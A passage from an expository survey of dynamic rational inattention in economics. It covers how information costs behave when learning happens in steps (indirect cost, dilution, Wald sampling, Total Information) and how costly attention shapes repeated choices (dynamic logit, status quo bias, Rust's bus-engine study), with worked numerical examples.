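and the middle terms no longer cancel. Suppose the driver leaves tomorrow whatever happens, and δ = 0.9. Learning everything today costs 0.111, her two-step plan costs 0.102, and leaving it all until tomorrow costs 0.100. She therefore waits. If waiting also postpones the payoff, she has a reason to hurry as well. In the continuous-time formula of *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025), one extra term comes from discounting and another from changes in the state, which make an agent's knowledge go out of date even when she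 learns nothing new.

An agent can merge several steps into one only if the merged signal is available. If the driver can ask only one yes-or-no question per round, getting the three-message signal about the bridge and the detours takes two rounds. Steiner and colleagues give another case, in which past states affect payoffs but the agent can learn only about the current state. She has to learn about each state while it lasts, even if she won't use the information until later.

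The chance to revise can matter when the agent acts between signals and the state changes. If the same road stayed clear all week and no news arrived, the driver could do all her learning before her first trip, using the same total attention as learning day by day. But if the clear road can change overnight, she can't learn on Monday what Tuesday's change will be. She has to decide on Monday how much to learn for that day's trip, knowing that some of it will still be useful on Tuesday. The number of opportunities to learn between one action and the next still makes no difference. Repeated decisions are more complicated still when the agent gets free observations after each action.

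The equivalence fails when news arrives after the agent has acquired her signal, because she can't take back the attention she spent on it. With the radio bulletin that named the clear road half the time, choosing early lowered the driver's net payoff by 0.029 and made her less accurate on days when the bulletin didn't name the road. If the neighbour's 60% tip comes after she has her signal, she is already 73.1% sure, so even a tip that contradicts her can't change her choice. Her best signal is therefore the one she would have chosen without a neighbour, and her net payoff is 0.620 instead of the 0.640 she gets when the tip comes first. This loss of 0.020 doesn't show in her choices, because she takes the clear road 73.1% of the time in both cases.

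## What does information cost when it can be gathered in steps?

A drug company that wants to know whether a new drug works can run one large trial, or it can run several small ones and use the early results to decide whether to run more and how to design them. Bloedel and Zhong use this example to separate the choice of what to learn from the choice of how to learn it. A static model describes only the first choice, so its cost function has to account for the second implicitly. Several economists have therefore started from the cost of a single step and derived the cost functions that result when the agent arranges her steps to keep the cost as low as possible.

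### Direct and indirect cost

The *direct cost* of a signal is the cost of acquiring it in one step, given what the agent believes at the time. The *indirect cost* is the lowest expected total cost of acquiring it when she can do so in steps, choosing each step based on the results so far. For the driver's phone calls about the bridge and the detours, the direct cost was 2 and the indirect cost was 1.2.

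*The Indirect Cost of Information* (Zhong 2020) puts few restrictions on the direct cost of information, which could be a laboratory's fee or mental effort. The agent can use any signal at any step, take as many steps as she likes and ignore anything she learns beyond her target. The costs of the steps add up, and waiting is free. Bloedel and Zhong's paper, which absorbed this work, makes the same assumptions. Taken literally, these assumptions fit best when people gather information quickly before a single decision, as in perception experiments that last seconds or shopping that takes minutes.

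An indirect cost is always *subadditive*. If the agent can split a signal into a first signal and follow-ups that depend on its result, then

indirect cost of the whole ≤ indirect cost of the first signal + average indirect cost of the follow-ups.

The indirect cost of a signal is the cost of the least costly way to acquire it. It can't exceed the indirect cost of a first signal plus the expected indirect cost of the follow-ups that complete it, because an agent could acquire the whole signal by acquiring each part in the least costly way. Indirect cost also never falls as a signal moves up the Blackwell order, because the agent can always acquire the more informative signal and ignore part of it.

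With finitely many states and a direct cost that varies continuously, these two properties describe indirect costs completely. If a cost has both, merging the last two steps of any plan into one doesn't raise the total, by subadditivity, and the agent can repeat this until only one step is left. No plan therefore costs less than acquiring the signal in one step. Bloedel and Zhong call such a cost *sequential learning-proof*, and their result means that an economist only has to check splits into two steps.

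Gathering information in steps doesn't lower a uniformly posterior separable cost, because the expected costs of the steps add up to exactly the cost of gathering it all at once. Steps also can't lower a cost equal to the expected distance the agent's beliefs move, because moving through intermediate beliefs can increase the total distance but never reduce it.

### A squared cost shrinks to nothing

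Now suppose the direct cost is the square of mutual information, I². The driver's usual signal carries I = 0.111, so it costs 0.0123 in one step. Instead, she could buy a diluted signal in each round, one that delivers the usual signal with probability 1/n and otherwise tells her nothing. She stops once it delivers. A diluted signal carries I/n units of information and costs (I/n)², and she needs n rounds on average, so she expects to pay

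n × (I/n)² = I²/n.

With n = 10 this is 0.00123, and it tends to zero as n grows. The same is true of any other signal, including one that reveals the state, so every signal has an indirect cost of zero. A static model with cost I² therefore describes someone who could have learned the same information at almost no cost by gathering it in small steps.

Some costs that rise faster than information do not collapse like this. Bloedel and Zhong show that if the direct cost is f(I), with f smooth and convex, dilution brings the total down to f′(0) × I. If the direct cost is I + I², the driver's cost is 0.123 in one step, and diluting can bring it as close as she likes to 0.111. She can't go lower, because each step costs at least the mutual information it carries and mutual information adds up across steps. The indirect cost in this case is therefore mutual information.

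Waiting is rarely free, of course. Zhong adds a cost of m for every round of delay. If the driver acquires x units of information per round at a cost of f(x), she needs I/x rounds on average and pays

(I/x) × [m + f(x)].

She therefore chooses x to minimize [m + f(x)]/x. Suppose f(x) = 50x² and m = 0.005. Her best x is then 0.01, and each unit of information costs (0.005 + 0.005)/0.01 = 1. The static driver also has λ = 1, so she chooses the same signal and is right 73.1% of the time. She takes about 11 rounds on average. Her total cost is 0.111, half for information and half for time. Quadrupling the cost of delay would double her λ, so a λ estimated from choices alone reflects the cost of delay as well as the cost of thinking.

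Zhong proves that no plan does better than spreading the signal evenly across rounds by dilution, whenever f is convex and applies to a subadditive cost. Dilution avoids two losses: the pieces of a signal can together cost more than the whole, because the cost is subadditive, and uneven costs across rounds can raise the total, because f is convex.

Bloedel and Zhong describe Moscarini and Smith's 2001 model as an extension of Wald's sequential sampling in which the decision maker pays to make each observation more precise and so controls how fast she learns. A hard limit on the speed of learning, like the capacity limit of Steiner and colleagues, has a similar effect to a convex cost. *Information Acquisition and the Timing of Actions* uses such a limit to spread learning over time.

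### When small steps are cheapest

With dilution, the agent's beliefs don't change until the whole signal arrives. She can also reach her final beliefs gradually, through a long series of weak signals. Whether this lowers the total cost depends on how much very weak signals cost.

Suppose the driver starts at even odds, and in each step her probability for the north road moves one percentage point up or down with equal chance. She stops when it is near 73.1% or 26.9%. Each step adds 0.01² to the expected squared distance from even odds, so she needs about 0.231² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 534 steps on average.

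| Direct cost of changing a belief by x | Total in one step | Total in steps of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.231 | 5.34 |
| x² | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| x⁴ | 0.0029 | 0.000005 |

As the steps shrink further, the total in the first row grows without limit and the total in the last row goes to zero. Squared mutual information behaves like the last row, because the mutual information of a weak signal is roughly proportional to x². The total stays finite and above zero only if the cost of a weak signal is proportional to the squared change in belief, though the factor can depend on the current belief.

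Call this factor k(p), where p is the agent's current probability for one of two states. For mutual information it is 1/[2p(1 − p)]. Now choose a measure of uncertainty Φ whose second derivative is −2k(p). A small step then costs the expected fall in Φ that it brings about, and a long series of small steps from p to final beliefs q costs

Φ(p) − the average of Φ(q),

which is a uniformly posterior separable cost. Starting from the k(p) of mutual information gives back entropy.

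Zhong says that a direct cost *favours incremental evidence* if it meets two conditions. First, a single Φ must fit the cost of weak signals at every belief. Such a Φ always exists with two states. With three or more, beliefs can move between the same two points by different routes, and all the routes must cost the same. Second, acquiring any signal in one step must cost at least as much as the fall in Φ, which is the cost of acquiring it in many small steps.

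The main theorem is that the indirect cost is uniformly posterior separable exactly when the direct cost favours incremental evidence. The theorem assumes that the direct cost respects the Blackwell order, that the squared-change approximation holds for weak signals, and that moving beliefs always costs at least some fixed multiple of the squared change. Favouring incremental evidence is sufficient because small steps cost a total equal to the fall in Φ, and no other plan costs less. Each step of any other plan costs at least its own fall in Φ, and these falls add up to the same total.

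The other half is harder to prove. The key is to show that splitting cannot lower the cost of the very weakest signals, so the factor k(p) is the same in the direct and the indirect cost. If the indirect cost is uniformly posterior separable, k(p) determines all of it. The second condition then follows because an indirect cost can't exceed the direct cost it came from. This half holds even if the agent can use only some plans, as long as acquiring the signal in one step is among them.

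Bloedel and Zhong also prove that a sequential learning-proof cost must be uniformly posterior separable if it varies smoothly enough with both the signal and the prior. In their proof, when the prior shifts slightly, the cost of reaching a given posterior has to change in proportion to the gap between prior and posterior. Adding up these changes recovers a single Φ. The result doesn't apply to the distance cost, because that cost has a kink where beliefs don't move.

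But the smoothness here is a property of the indirect cost. By the theorem about incremental evidence, it requires a strong condition on the direct cost, which is that acquiring a lot of information at once must never cost less than gathering it in small steps. A laboratory that discounts large trials heavily enough violates this condition, even if its prices vary smoothly with the size of the trial.

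### Wald's investigator

The link between small steps and posterior separable costs goes back to Stephen Morris and Philipp Strack, who in 2019 studied a continuous version of Wald's problem. In their model, an investigator watches a noisy stream of evidence that she can't influence, incurs a cost for every moment she watches, and chooses only when to stop. As Bloedel and Zhong report, Morris and Strack showed that with two states a suitable stopping rule can produce any signal that never rules a state out completely, and that the expected cost is uniformly posterior separable.

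When each minute costs the same, the formula is easy to derive. Measure the driver's belief by its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which are zero at even odds and 1 at 73.1%. Suppose the evidence raises them by d per minute on average if the north road is clear and lowers them by d if the south road is. She stops at 1 or −1. If north is clear, she ends at 1 with probability 0.731 and at −1 with probability 0.269, so her log-odds rise by 0.462 on average. That takes 0.462/d minutes. If a minute costs c, an accuracy of a therefore costs

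(c/d) × (2a − 1) × ln[a/(1 − a)].

The table sets c/d at 0.24, so that this cost and mutual information agree at an accuracy of 73.1%.

| Accuracy, starting from even odds | Mutual information | Cost of Wald's sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.800 | 0.193 | 0.200 |
| 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.422 |
| 0.990 | 0.637 | 1.081 |
| 1.000 | 0.693 | infinite |

The two costs are nearly the same for a driver who is content to be 80% sure, but very different for someone who needs to be nearly certain, such as a drug regulator. The choice between the two costs therefore matters most when mistakes are very harmful.

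With three or more states, an investigator who controls only when to stop can produce just a small part of all possible signals. This restriction disappears if she can also choose which evidence to look at, as agents can in the models of Zhong and of Bloedel and Zhong.

### Fixed fees and changing beliefs

Uniformly posterior separable costs depend on the prior, which seems wrong for some kinds of research. If the cost is mutual information, the radio report that is right 73.1% of the time costs 0.111 for a driver with even odds and only 0.005 for one who is 99% sure of the north road. This is reasonable if the cost represents the effort of absorbing the report, but not if it represents the price of a laboratory trial, since a laboratory doesn't charge less when its client is confident of the result.

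Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz designed the cost function in *The Cost of Information* for information that can be gathered in steps. Two of its axioms express constant marginal cost. Generating two independent signals costs the sum of their separate costs, and generating a signal with probability one half costs half as much as generating it for certain. Together with monotonicity and continuity, these axioms imply that the cost is a weighted sum over pairs of states. Each term measures how strongly the signal is expected to favor one state over the other when the first is true. The weights are fixed, so the cost does not depend on the prior.

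Mutual information violates the first axiom. Unlimited independent radio reports would reveal the clear road and cost the driver 0.693, about six times as much as one report. Bloedel and Zhong note that this low cost of certainty can affect economic predictions. In one model of portfolio choice, an investor with mutual-information costs studies a single asset and diversifies too little, while an investor with constant marginal costs studies all the assets and diversifies.

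Bloedel and Zhong respond that independence from the prior makes sense for the direct cost but not, in general, for the indirect cost. The driver who was 80% sure of the north road planned to buy a second radio report only if the first named the south road. At a fee of 1 per report, she expected to pay 1.36. With even odds, the same plan costs 1.50 on average. The expected cost of the resulting signal therefore depends on her beliefs, even though the fee and the plan are the same in both cases.

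They also show that the conflict is hard to avoid. If an indirect cost is finite for every signal and doesn't depend on the prior, it must be the same for every question that sorts the states into groups and gets an exact answer. Learning which half of a map contains a treasure would cost as much as learning the exact spot. If the cost instead adds up over independent signals, as constant marginal cost requires, and doesn't depend on the prior, it must be zero.

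Bloedel and Zhong call the remaining cost *Total Information*. It keeps the terms of Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz's cost but weights those for each true state by the agent's probability for that state. In the example, fixed equal weights give 1.50 for both drivers. Belief weights give 1.50 for one and 1.36 for the other, which is what they expect to pay. Subject to a technical condition, Total Information is the only sequential learning-proof cost for which buying independent signals together, under a given prior, costs the sum of their separate prices. It is also uniformly posterior separable, so the agent pays the same whether she runs her trials one by one, in a batch or as a single large study.

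With two states and equal weights, Total Information is the cost of Wald's sampling, and a direct cost that does not depend on the prior can generate it. This is the only case in which such a direct cost leads to a uniformly posterior separable indirect cost. With three or more states, Zhong finds that no such direct cost exists, because the cost of moving beliefs in small steps then depends on the route. A company that pays fixed fees to compare three drugs still has an indirect cost, but it falls outside the uniformly posterior separable class that most applied models use.

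Bloedel and Zhong recommend Total Information for producing new information and mutual information for processing existing information. Sims drew a similar distinction between a clinical trial and a look outside. In the 2025 version of their paper, Bloedel and Zhong stress that indirect costs are often easy to calculate from direct ones. Bordoli and Iijima (2025) continue the work on one-step costs in *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence*, where they characterise convex costs with axioms that include sub-additivity.

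### What the static summary leaves out

Hébert and Woodford (2023), in *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time*, model how an agent gathers information before deciding. She can choose any kind of signal at every moment, but she can gather only so much information per unit of time, and delay lowers her payoff. Her beliefs may wander continuously as weak evidence comes in, or stay put for a while and then jump.

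According to Bloedel and Zhong, wandering is optimal if a jump between any two beliefs costs at least as much as moving between them in small steps. The distance cost in the first row of the earlier table fails this condition, since 534 small steps cost 5.34 and one large step costs 0.231. An agent with that cost waits for a jump.

Hébert and Woodford show that the agent's choice probabilities in each state are still identical to those of a static rational inattention model. In the wandering case, the reason is similar to the one under the capacity limit of Steiner and colleagues: the agent uses her whole budget at every moment, so a cost of time is equivalent to a constant cost per unit of information. According to Bloedel and Zhong, the result for this case covers decisions with no more actions than states.

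A static model with a uniformly posterior separable cost can therefore summarise a dynamic process, whether the agent is patient or can only learn at a limited speed. If the cost is squared or ignores the prior, the static model generally can't do this, and it needs a separate reason why the agent learns in a single step, such as a deadline or a contract for one report.

Even a correct summary doesn't determine when the agent decides or what she believes in the meantime. Suppose two drivers both face a cost of 1 per unit of mutual information and gather 0.01 units a round. The first dilutes her signal, so each round she has a 9% chance of receiving all of it and otherwise learns nothing. The second receives weak evidence that moves her probability up or down by about seven percentage points each round. Both take about 11 rounds on average and choose the clear road 73.1% of the time, so a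 static model can't distinguish them. Yet the first driver sometimes decides after one round, while the second can't reach a probability of 73.1% before the fourth.

Predicting such differences requires a model of the process. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) derive the joint distribution of choices and decision times for an agent who is unsure how much she would like each of two options and incurs a constant cost per unit of time to find out. Hébert and Woodford's wandering case leads to a variant of the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe a decision as noisy evidence building up to a threshold.

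Interim beliefs matter when something interrupts the plan. If both drivers unexpectedly have to leave after three rounds, the first has probably learned nothing yet and takes the clear road 56% of the time. The second has partial evidence and takes the clear road 61% of the time.

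## How does attention change when the agent acts repeatedly in a changing world?

An agent who acts only once, on a fact that stays the same, has little reason to care when she learns it. But most decisions recur, and the facts behind them change. For example, a dispatcher sends a van out every morning by a north road or a south road. Exactly one road is clear each day, usually the same one as the day before. Getting the van through is worth 1. For now, we assume the dispatcher never hears how the trip went.

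Steiner and colleagues solve a general class of such problems and find that the agent's choices follow the logit formula of the static model, except that each action's payoff also includes its consequences for later periods, and the default rule depends on what has happened so far.

### What the agent maximises

In each period, the agent gets a costly signal, acts, and then receives a free observation, as before. The signal can be about present and past states. The state can follow any random process, and payoffs can depend on the whole history of states and actions.

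Let z stand for everything she has seen before today, all of which she remembers, and let θ be the list of states up to today. The cost of today's signal x is λ times the *conditional mutual information*

I(θ; x | z) = H(θ | z) − the average of H(θ | z and x),

where H(θ | z) is the entropy of her beliefs about θ once she has seen z. She therefore pays only for what the signal adds to what she already knows. Her aim is to maximise the expected discounted sum, over all periods, of

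payoff − λ × I(θ; x | z).

From here on λ equals 1, unless stated otherwise.

### One message per action

In the static model, the agent merges any two messages that lead to the same action, because distinguishing them takes attention without changing the action. This argument is incomplete when the agent acts repeatedly. Suppose two messages on Monday would both lead the dispatcher to send the van north, but one would leave her 80% sure and the other 95% sure. The difference doesn't affect what she does on Monday, but it could help her decide whether to check again on Tuesday.

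An agent can merge messages that lead to the same action today, even if the difference between them will matter later, because she can acquire the missing information when she needs it. By the chain rule for mutual information, waiting doesn't change the information cost, and if she discounts the future, a later cost weighs less. Steiner and colleagues prove that some optimal plan uses at most one message per action in each period. Under such a plan, her past actions and free observations record everything she knows.

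The proof relies on a cost proportional to mutual information. If the cost were the square of the information acquired in a period, the dispatcher might learn some of Tuesday's information on Monday, because splitting the learning over two days would lower the total cost. The proof also requires the costly signal and the free observation to be conditionally independent given the states, the action and earlier free observations. This condition fails if, for example, a free report arrives every evening in code and the dispatcher can buy the key in the morning. The key contains no information about the roads and doesn't affect which way she sends the van, but she may still want it so that she can read the report.

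### Why working backwards is not enough

Economists usually solve dynamic problems with the *Bellman equation*, which sets the value of an agent's position today equal to today's payoff plus the expected value of tomorrow's position. Here the agent's position includes her beliefs. Ideally, the equation would turn each day into a static attention problem whose payoffs include the expected value of tomorrow's position.

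But those problems differ from the static problem, where an action's expected payoff is linear in the agent's belief. Sending the van north is worth 0.5 if she is 50% sure that north is clear and 0.7 if she is 70% sure. The value of starting tomorrow with a given belief is a curved function of that belief. If tomorrow is the final day, starting it at even odds is worth 0.620 to her, and starting it 70% sure of either road is worth 0.702. A signal today that moves her from even odds to 70% in one direction or the other therefore raises tomorrow's value by 0.082, even though her belief is unchanged on average. The methods that solve the static problem don't allow for such payoffs.

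### A default rule and observed states

Steiner and colleagues avoid the difficulty by extending their account of the static model, in which the agent sets a default rule, observes the state and incurs a penalty for departing from the rule. The default q(a|z) can now depend on the history z, and the penalty for choosing the probabilities p(a|θ,z) instead is the average of ln[p(a|θ,z)/q(a|z)]. This problem has the same solution as the original one, but the agent has no beliefs to update because she observes the state.

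Two properties of entropy make the problems equivalent. The first is symmetry, which means that a signal recommending an action carries as much information about the states as the states carry about the action. The information cost is therefore the entropy of the action given z, minus its entropy given both z and the states.

The other property concerns forecasts. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to a set of outcomes and receives the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurs. She does best on average by reporting her true probabilities, and her expected score is then minus the entropy. The entropy of the action given z can therefore be replaced by a choice of q, in which the agent "forecasts" her own behaviour from z alone. The objective becomes the expected discounted sum of

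u + ln q(a|z) − ln p(a|θ,z),

which she maximises over both p and q. The best q is her average behaviour after each history.

For a fixed q, the value of tomorrow depends only on the history of states, actions and free observations, and no longer on beliefs. Its expected value is therefore linear in the probabilities of the states again, so the Bellman equation now works.

### Dynamic logit with a moving bias

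Solving backwards for a fixed q, and then choosing the best q, gives

p(a|θ,z) ∝ q(a|z) × exp[u(a,θ) + δ × expected V tomorrow],

where δ is the discount factor and V(θ,z) is the logarithm of the sum, over all actions, of the expression on the right. Without q, this is *dynamic logit*, a standard model of repeated choice that John Rust introduced in the 1980s. The agent behaves like a dynamic logit chooser with payoffs u + ln q.

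The result also breaks the dynamic problem into static ones, one for each history. In each, the payoff is today's payoff plus the expected V, and the prior is the agent's belief after that history. The problems are linked because the priors depend on how she chose earlier and the payoffs depend on how she will choose later. But when she solves today's problem, she can treat V as given and ignore the effect of today's signal on tomorrow's beliefs.

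Steiner and colleagues compare this with a team that has one member for each period. All members want the same thing, and each sees past actions but not the rules that produced them. If Monday's member changed her rule, Tuesday's member would not know and would carry on as before, so Monday's member takes Tuesday's behaviour as fixed.

If the agent never takes some action after a given history, Bayes' rule can't be used to work out what she would believe if she took it, yet whether the action is worthwhile depends on those beliefs. Steiner and colleagues solve this problem by requiring every action to have a small minimum probability and then letting that minimum shrink to zero.

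### Forecasting the demand for bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either did ordinary maintenance or replaced the engine. In his model, Rust attributed the unpredictable part of these decisions to factors that Zurcher saw but the economist did not. He used the model to estimate what replacing an engine cost the company, including disruption as well as the engine's price, and then to forecast how many engines the company would buy at other prices. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, replicated the original estimates.

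If the decisions were unpredictable because checking engines takes attention, the same formula would fit the data equally well, but part of the estimated cost would be −ln q, a *virtual cost* that is high for actions the agent rarely takes. This part changes with the price. According to Steiner and colleagues, a forecast that holds it fixed understates how strongly demand responds.

A one-period example shows how large the error can be. There is a 10% chance that a manager's engine is failing. Running a failing engine costs her 6, and a new engine costs 3. With λ = 1, her best plan is to replace 55% of failing engines and 0.3% of sound ones, or 5.8% of all engines. An economist who later learns which engines were failing and fits an ordinary logit will estimate the cost of replacement at 5.8. This is the engine's cost of 3 plus 2.8 for the virtual cost of replacing rather than keeping.

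| Price of an engine | Share replaced, forecast with the virtual cost held fixed | Share replaced by the inattentive manager |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| 3.0 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 3.5 | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 4.0 | 3.2% | 0 |

When the price rises, the manager has less reason to buy an engine and less reason to check whether she needs one. At a price of 4, she stops checking.

An economist can correct the forecast by subtracting the virtual cost from the estimated cost, which leaves the true cost. The virtual cost is observable because it equals minus the logarithm of how often the agent takes the action after a given history. To make a new forecast, the economist must then solve for the default rule again at the new price.

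Steiner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to John Kennan and James Walker's 2011 study of migration, which estimated surprisingly high costs of moving. Moves are rare, so some of that cost may be virtual. A subsidy for moving would then have a larger effect than the study predicts, since it would also encourage people to learn about wages elsewhere.

*Endogenous Inertia In Complex Choices* (Montanari, 2023) estimates a dynamic model of this type on Medicare Part D, the US programme of prescription drug insurance for older people. Enrollees rarely change plans, although switching is free and takes a few clicks. An earlier study had inferred switching costs as high as $1,700, but in Montanari's model these costs are virtual and average about $351. They also respond to policy. In a simulation, capping what patients pay for drugs raised switching by 20% because it changed how much enrollees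 could gain by studying the plans.

These calculations attribute all of the randomness to costly information, while Rust attributed it all to unobserved considerations. Both probably matter in practice. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) allows for both, but only for a choice made once.

### Two mornings

Steiner and colleagues first apply their solution to an agent who acts twice. For the dispatcher, each road is equally likely to be clear on Monday, and the clear road changes overnight with probability γ. She doesn't discount future payoffs.

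Suppose she plans to learn nothing on Tuesday and to repeat Monday's choice. If she picks the clear road on Monday, she earns 1 that day and 1 − γ on average the next. If she picks the jammed one, she earns 0 and then γ. The difference is 2 − 2γ, so Monday is a static problem in which being right is worth 2 − 2γ, and her accuracy is

e^(2−2γ) ÷ (1 + e^(2−2γ)).

With γ = 0.1, the chance that the road is clear is 85.8% at first and falls to 78.7% by Tuesday. A dispatcher facing a single decision stops gathering information once she is more than 73.1% sure, so she gathers none on Tuesday and the plan is optimal.

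| Chance that the clear road changes | Accuracy on Monday | Accuracy on Tuesday | Chance that she changes roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.858 | 0.787 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.814 | 0.731 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.763 | 0.731 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.50 |

She never changes roads if γ is below about 0.16, the point at which one night reduces Monday's certainty to 73.1%. This is not because she prefers whatever she did before, since she changes roads half the time when the two days are unrelated (γ = 0.5). But an observer who saw the roads as well as her choices might conclude that she has such a preference, a pattern that psychologists call *status quo bias*.

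She also does worse on the second day, or at best equally well. She chooses when to learn, and she learns more on Monday because she can use the information on both days. If she instead received one independent report of the same quality each morning, she would do better on Tuesday, when she would have two reports.

The order of events also matters. If she could learn about both days at once on Monday morning, with γ = 0.1, she would still choose the same road for both days, but she would be right 84.3% of the time on each. In the original problem, her accuracy falls from Monday to Tuesday because she can't yet learn directly about Tuesday when information is most valuable to her.

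### Inertia in the long run

If the dispatcher continues indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.9 and γ = 0.1, then after the first few days her choice on any morning depends only on which road is clear and which one she used the day before. As long as she acquires some information every day, she holds the same belief each time she chooses a given road, whatever she believed beforehand. Her last action therefore summarises everything she knows. Although this model gives her more flexibility, its solution is simpler than that of a model with reports of fixed quality, where her choice would depend on every report she had ever seen.

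With these numbers, she is 88.4% sure that the road she picks is clear. The next morning she is 80.7% sure that the same road is clear, and she gathers enough information to return to 88.4%. If she was using the clear road and the clear road has just switched, she still sends the van the old way 54% of the time. On average she takes about two days to catch up with a change that lasts. If the clear road hasn't switched, she leaves the right road only 1.4% of the time.

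These errors balance, so she repeats the previous day's road 90% of the time, exactly as often as the clear road stays the same. Steiner and colleagues show more generally that if a two-valued state tends to persist and the agent keeps acquiring information, her actions persist too. They also find that raising the reward for correctly choosing one action makes her, if anything, less certain when she chooses it. She accepts weaker evidence for that action and requires stronger evidence for the other.

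### Free feedback can lower accuracy

So far, the dispatcher has not heard how her trips went. Suppose the van's driver now reports to her each evening, free of charge. This example uses γ = 0.3 and keeps the discount factor at 0.9. The figures are daily averages once she has settled into a routine.

| What she hears each evening | Accuracy | Cost of the information she buys | Payoff minus cost |
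|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.760 | 0.120 | 0.640 |
| A report that is right 75% of the time | 0.749 | 0.098 | 0.652 |
| The truth | 0.731 | 0.029 | 0.702 |

Better reports make her less accurate because they give her less reason to buy information herself. Without them, what she learns in the morning also helps her the next day, so she buys more information than a single trip would justify. If she learns the truth every evening, her own research has no further use after that, so she buys only what is worth having for one trip. She is still better off overall, because she saves more on information than she loses through mistakes.

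The drop occurs because the agent expects feedback, and a tip she expects tomorrow makes today's information less valuable. A free tip that arrives before she chooses her signal only replaces information she would have acquired anyway, provided it leaves her less sure than she intends to become.

The effect disappears if the feedback is informative enough. With γ = 0.1, hearing the truth each evening would leave her 90% sure the next morning. She would buy no information and be right 90% of the time, against 88.4% with no reports. This limits what we can conclude from the example that Steiner and colleagues plot, where the discount factor is 0.9 and the state changes with probability 0.9, which makes it as predictable as one that changes with probability 0.1. The accuracy that their agent aims for when she buys information falls steadily as feedback improves. But when feedback is perfect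 she buys none, so the plotted accuracy understates how often she is right.

### Decision times under a capacity limit

The last application is the one with the capacity limit, in which an agent acts once on a fixed two-valued state, processes at most κ units of information per period and loses c for each period she waits. She has to decide by some final date. If κ is too small for her to become certain by then, and c lies within a certain range, one optimal plan keeps her accuracy constant at

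exp(κ/c) ÷ (1 + exp(κ/c)).

It also gives her the same chance of deciding in every period before the last. For example, if κ and c are both 0.02 and she has 20 periods, she is right 73.1% of the time. She has about an 18% chance of deciding in each period she reaches, and takes five or six periods on average.

Accuracy is constant because the agent could otherwise do better by shifting effort between earlier and later decisions. If her early decisions were more accurate than her late ones, she could be slightly less careful early and use the freed capacity later, when it would help more.

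To prove the result, Steiner and colleagues first let the agent save unused capacity. A unit of capacity then has a constant price of c/κ, and the problem fits their general model. Since mutual information adds up over steps, an agent who can't save capacity can achieve the same outcome by learning steadily while she waits. One message per action isn't enough here, because she needs two messages that lead her to decide and two that lead her to wait, with one in each pair favouring each state.

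At a given waiting cost, people with more capacity are always more accurate but not always faster, because decisions are slowest at intermediate capacity. In an experiment, the slower people can therefore be more accurate or less accurate than the faster ones, depending on their capacities. For any one person, accuracy is unrelated to speed unless her capacity or the cost of waiting changes.

### Other costs and longer horizons

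The logit formula and the rewriting with observed states both depend on an entropy-based information cost. *Dynamic discrete choice under rational inattention* (Miao and Xing, 2023) shows why the rewriting fails for other uniformly posterior separable costs. If information about some states costs more than information about others, the default rule that minimises the cost of departures gives extra weight to the states with costlier information. The default rule then no longer equals the agent's average behaviour, so the original and rewritten problems have different solutions.

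Miao and Xing work with the agent's beliefs instead. In their method, learning more today costs attention now but leaves her less uncertain tomorrow, which reduces what she has to spend then. They require that

Φ(belief after today's signal) − δ × Φ(belief at the start of tomorrow)

be a concave function of today's belief, where Φ is the measure of uncertainty behind the cost. When this holds, one message per action is again sufficient, and the problem again breaks into linked static ones. Shannon's entropy always satisfies the condition. Other measures satisfy it in some environments, for instance when each period's state is drawn afresh.

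They also show that never switching results from short horizons. In one example with entropy costs, six periods, a discount factor of 0.8 and a state that changes with probability 0.03, the agent repeats her last action with probability 0.97 in the second period and 0.973 in the third. From the fourth period on she always repeats it, because new information has too few remaining uses. With no final period, she repeats her action exactly as often as the state repeats, so she keeps switching. The bias is therefore a sound prediction for someone who makes a few related decisions, but not for someone who makes them indefinitely.

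The result changes if actions influence the state. Suppose tomorrow's state matches today's action with probability α, whatever today's state is. With two periods, entropy costs and λ = 1, the agent never switches actions if α exceeds 73.1%. In Miao and Xing's numerical solutions, this pattern also holds over longer horizons. A group of identical people would then split, with half choosing each action and staying with it. Miao and Xing compare this to the belief polarisation that psychologists describe.

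Calculating such solutions requires iteration. *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017), a control engineering paper, gives an algorithm that starts with a guess at the agent's behaviour. The algorithm works forwards to find the beliefs this behaviour produces, then backwards to find the values and an improved guess, and repeats until the guesses converge. Miao and Xing extend it to infinite horizons and other information costs.

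The main practical obstacle is the history z, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of periods. The obstacle disappears if the agent takes every action with positive probability after every history, since only her last action then matters. But optimal plans often rule some actions out, as Hentall-MacCuish points out in *Costly Attention and Retirement*, a study of how people in the UK learn their pension age. People who then take the same action can still hold different beliefs, so Hentall-MacCuish keeps track of beliefs instead of histories. Tomorrow's beliefs depend on today's default rule, which is still unknown, so he guesses the rule, derives the beliefs and solves for the rule again until the rule and the beliefs are consistent. Removing actions that could never be optimal makes this much faster. Households in the model can have up to 1,500 options,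 and in over half of all cases only one remains.

*Control costs, rational inattention, and retail price dynamics* (Costain, Nakov and Rodari, 2021) models an agent who remembers only the signals of the last few periods. Her choices follow the same formula as before, and they approach those of an agent with perfect memory as the number of remembered periods grows. The paper applies the model to a shop that chooses between keeping its price, returning to one it remembers and setting a new one. The simulations suggest that the difficulty of deciding, including limited memory, explains why shops keep returning to the same few prices. The frequent jumps between those prices come mainly from differences among customers, which can make it profitable to alternate between a high price and a low one.

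## When does the next thing to attend to depend on what was just learned?

In some dynamic models, the agent can plan all her attention at the start. What she learns changes her actions, but never what she looks at next or how closely. In other models, she has to see each result before she knows where to look next, or whether to look at all. Which case applies depends on how much uncertainty each possible result leaves and how much she would gain by reducing it.

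### Tracking one changing quantity

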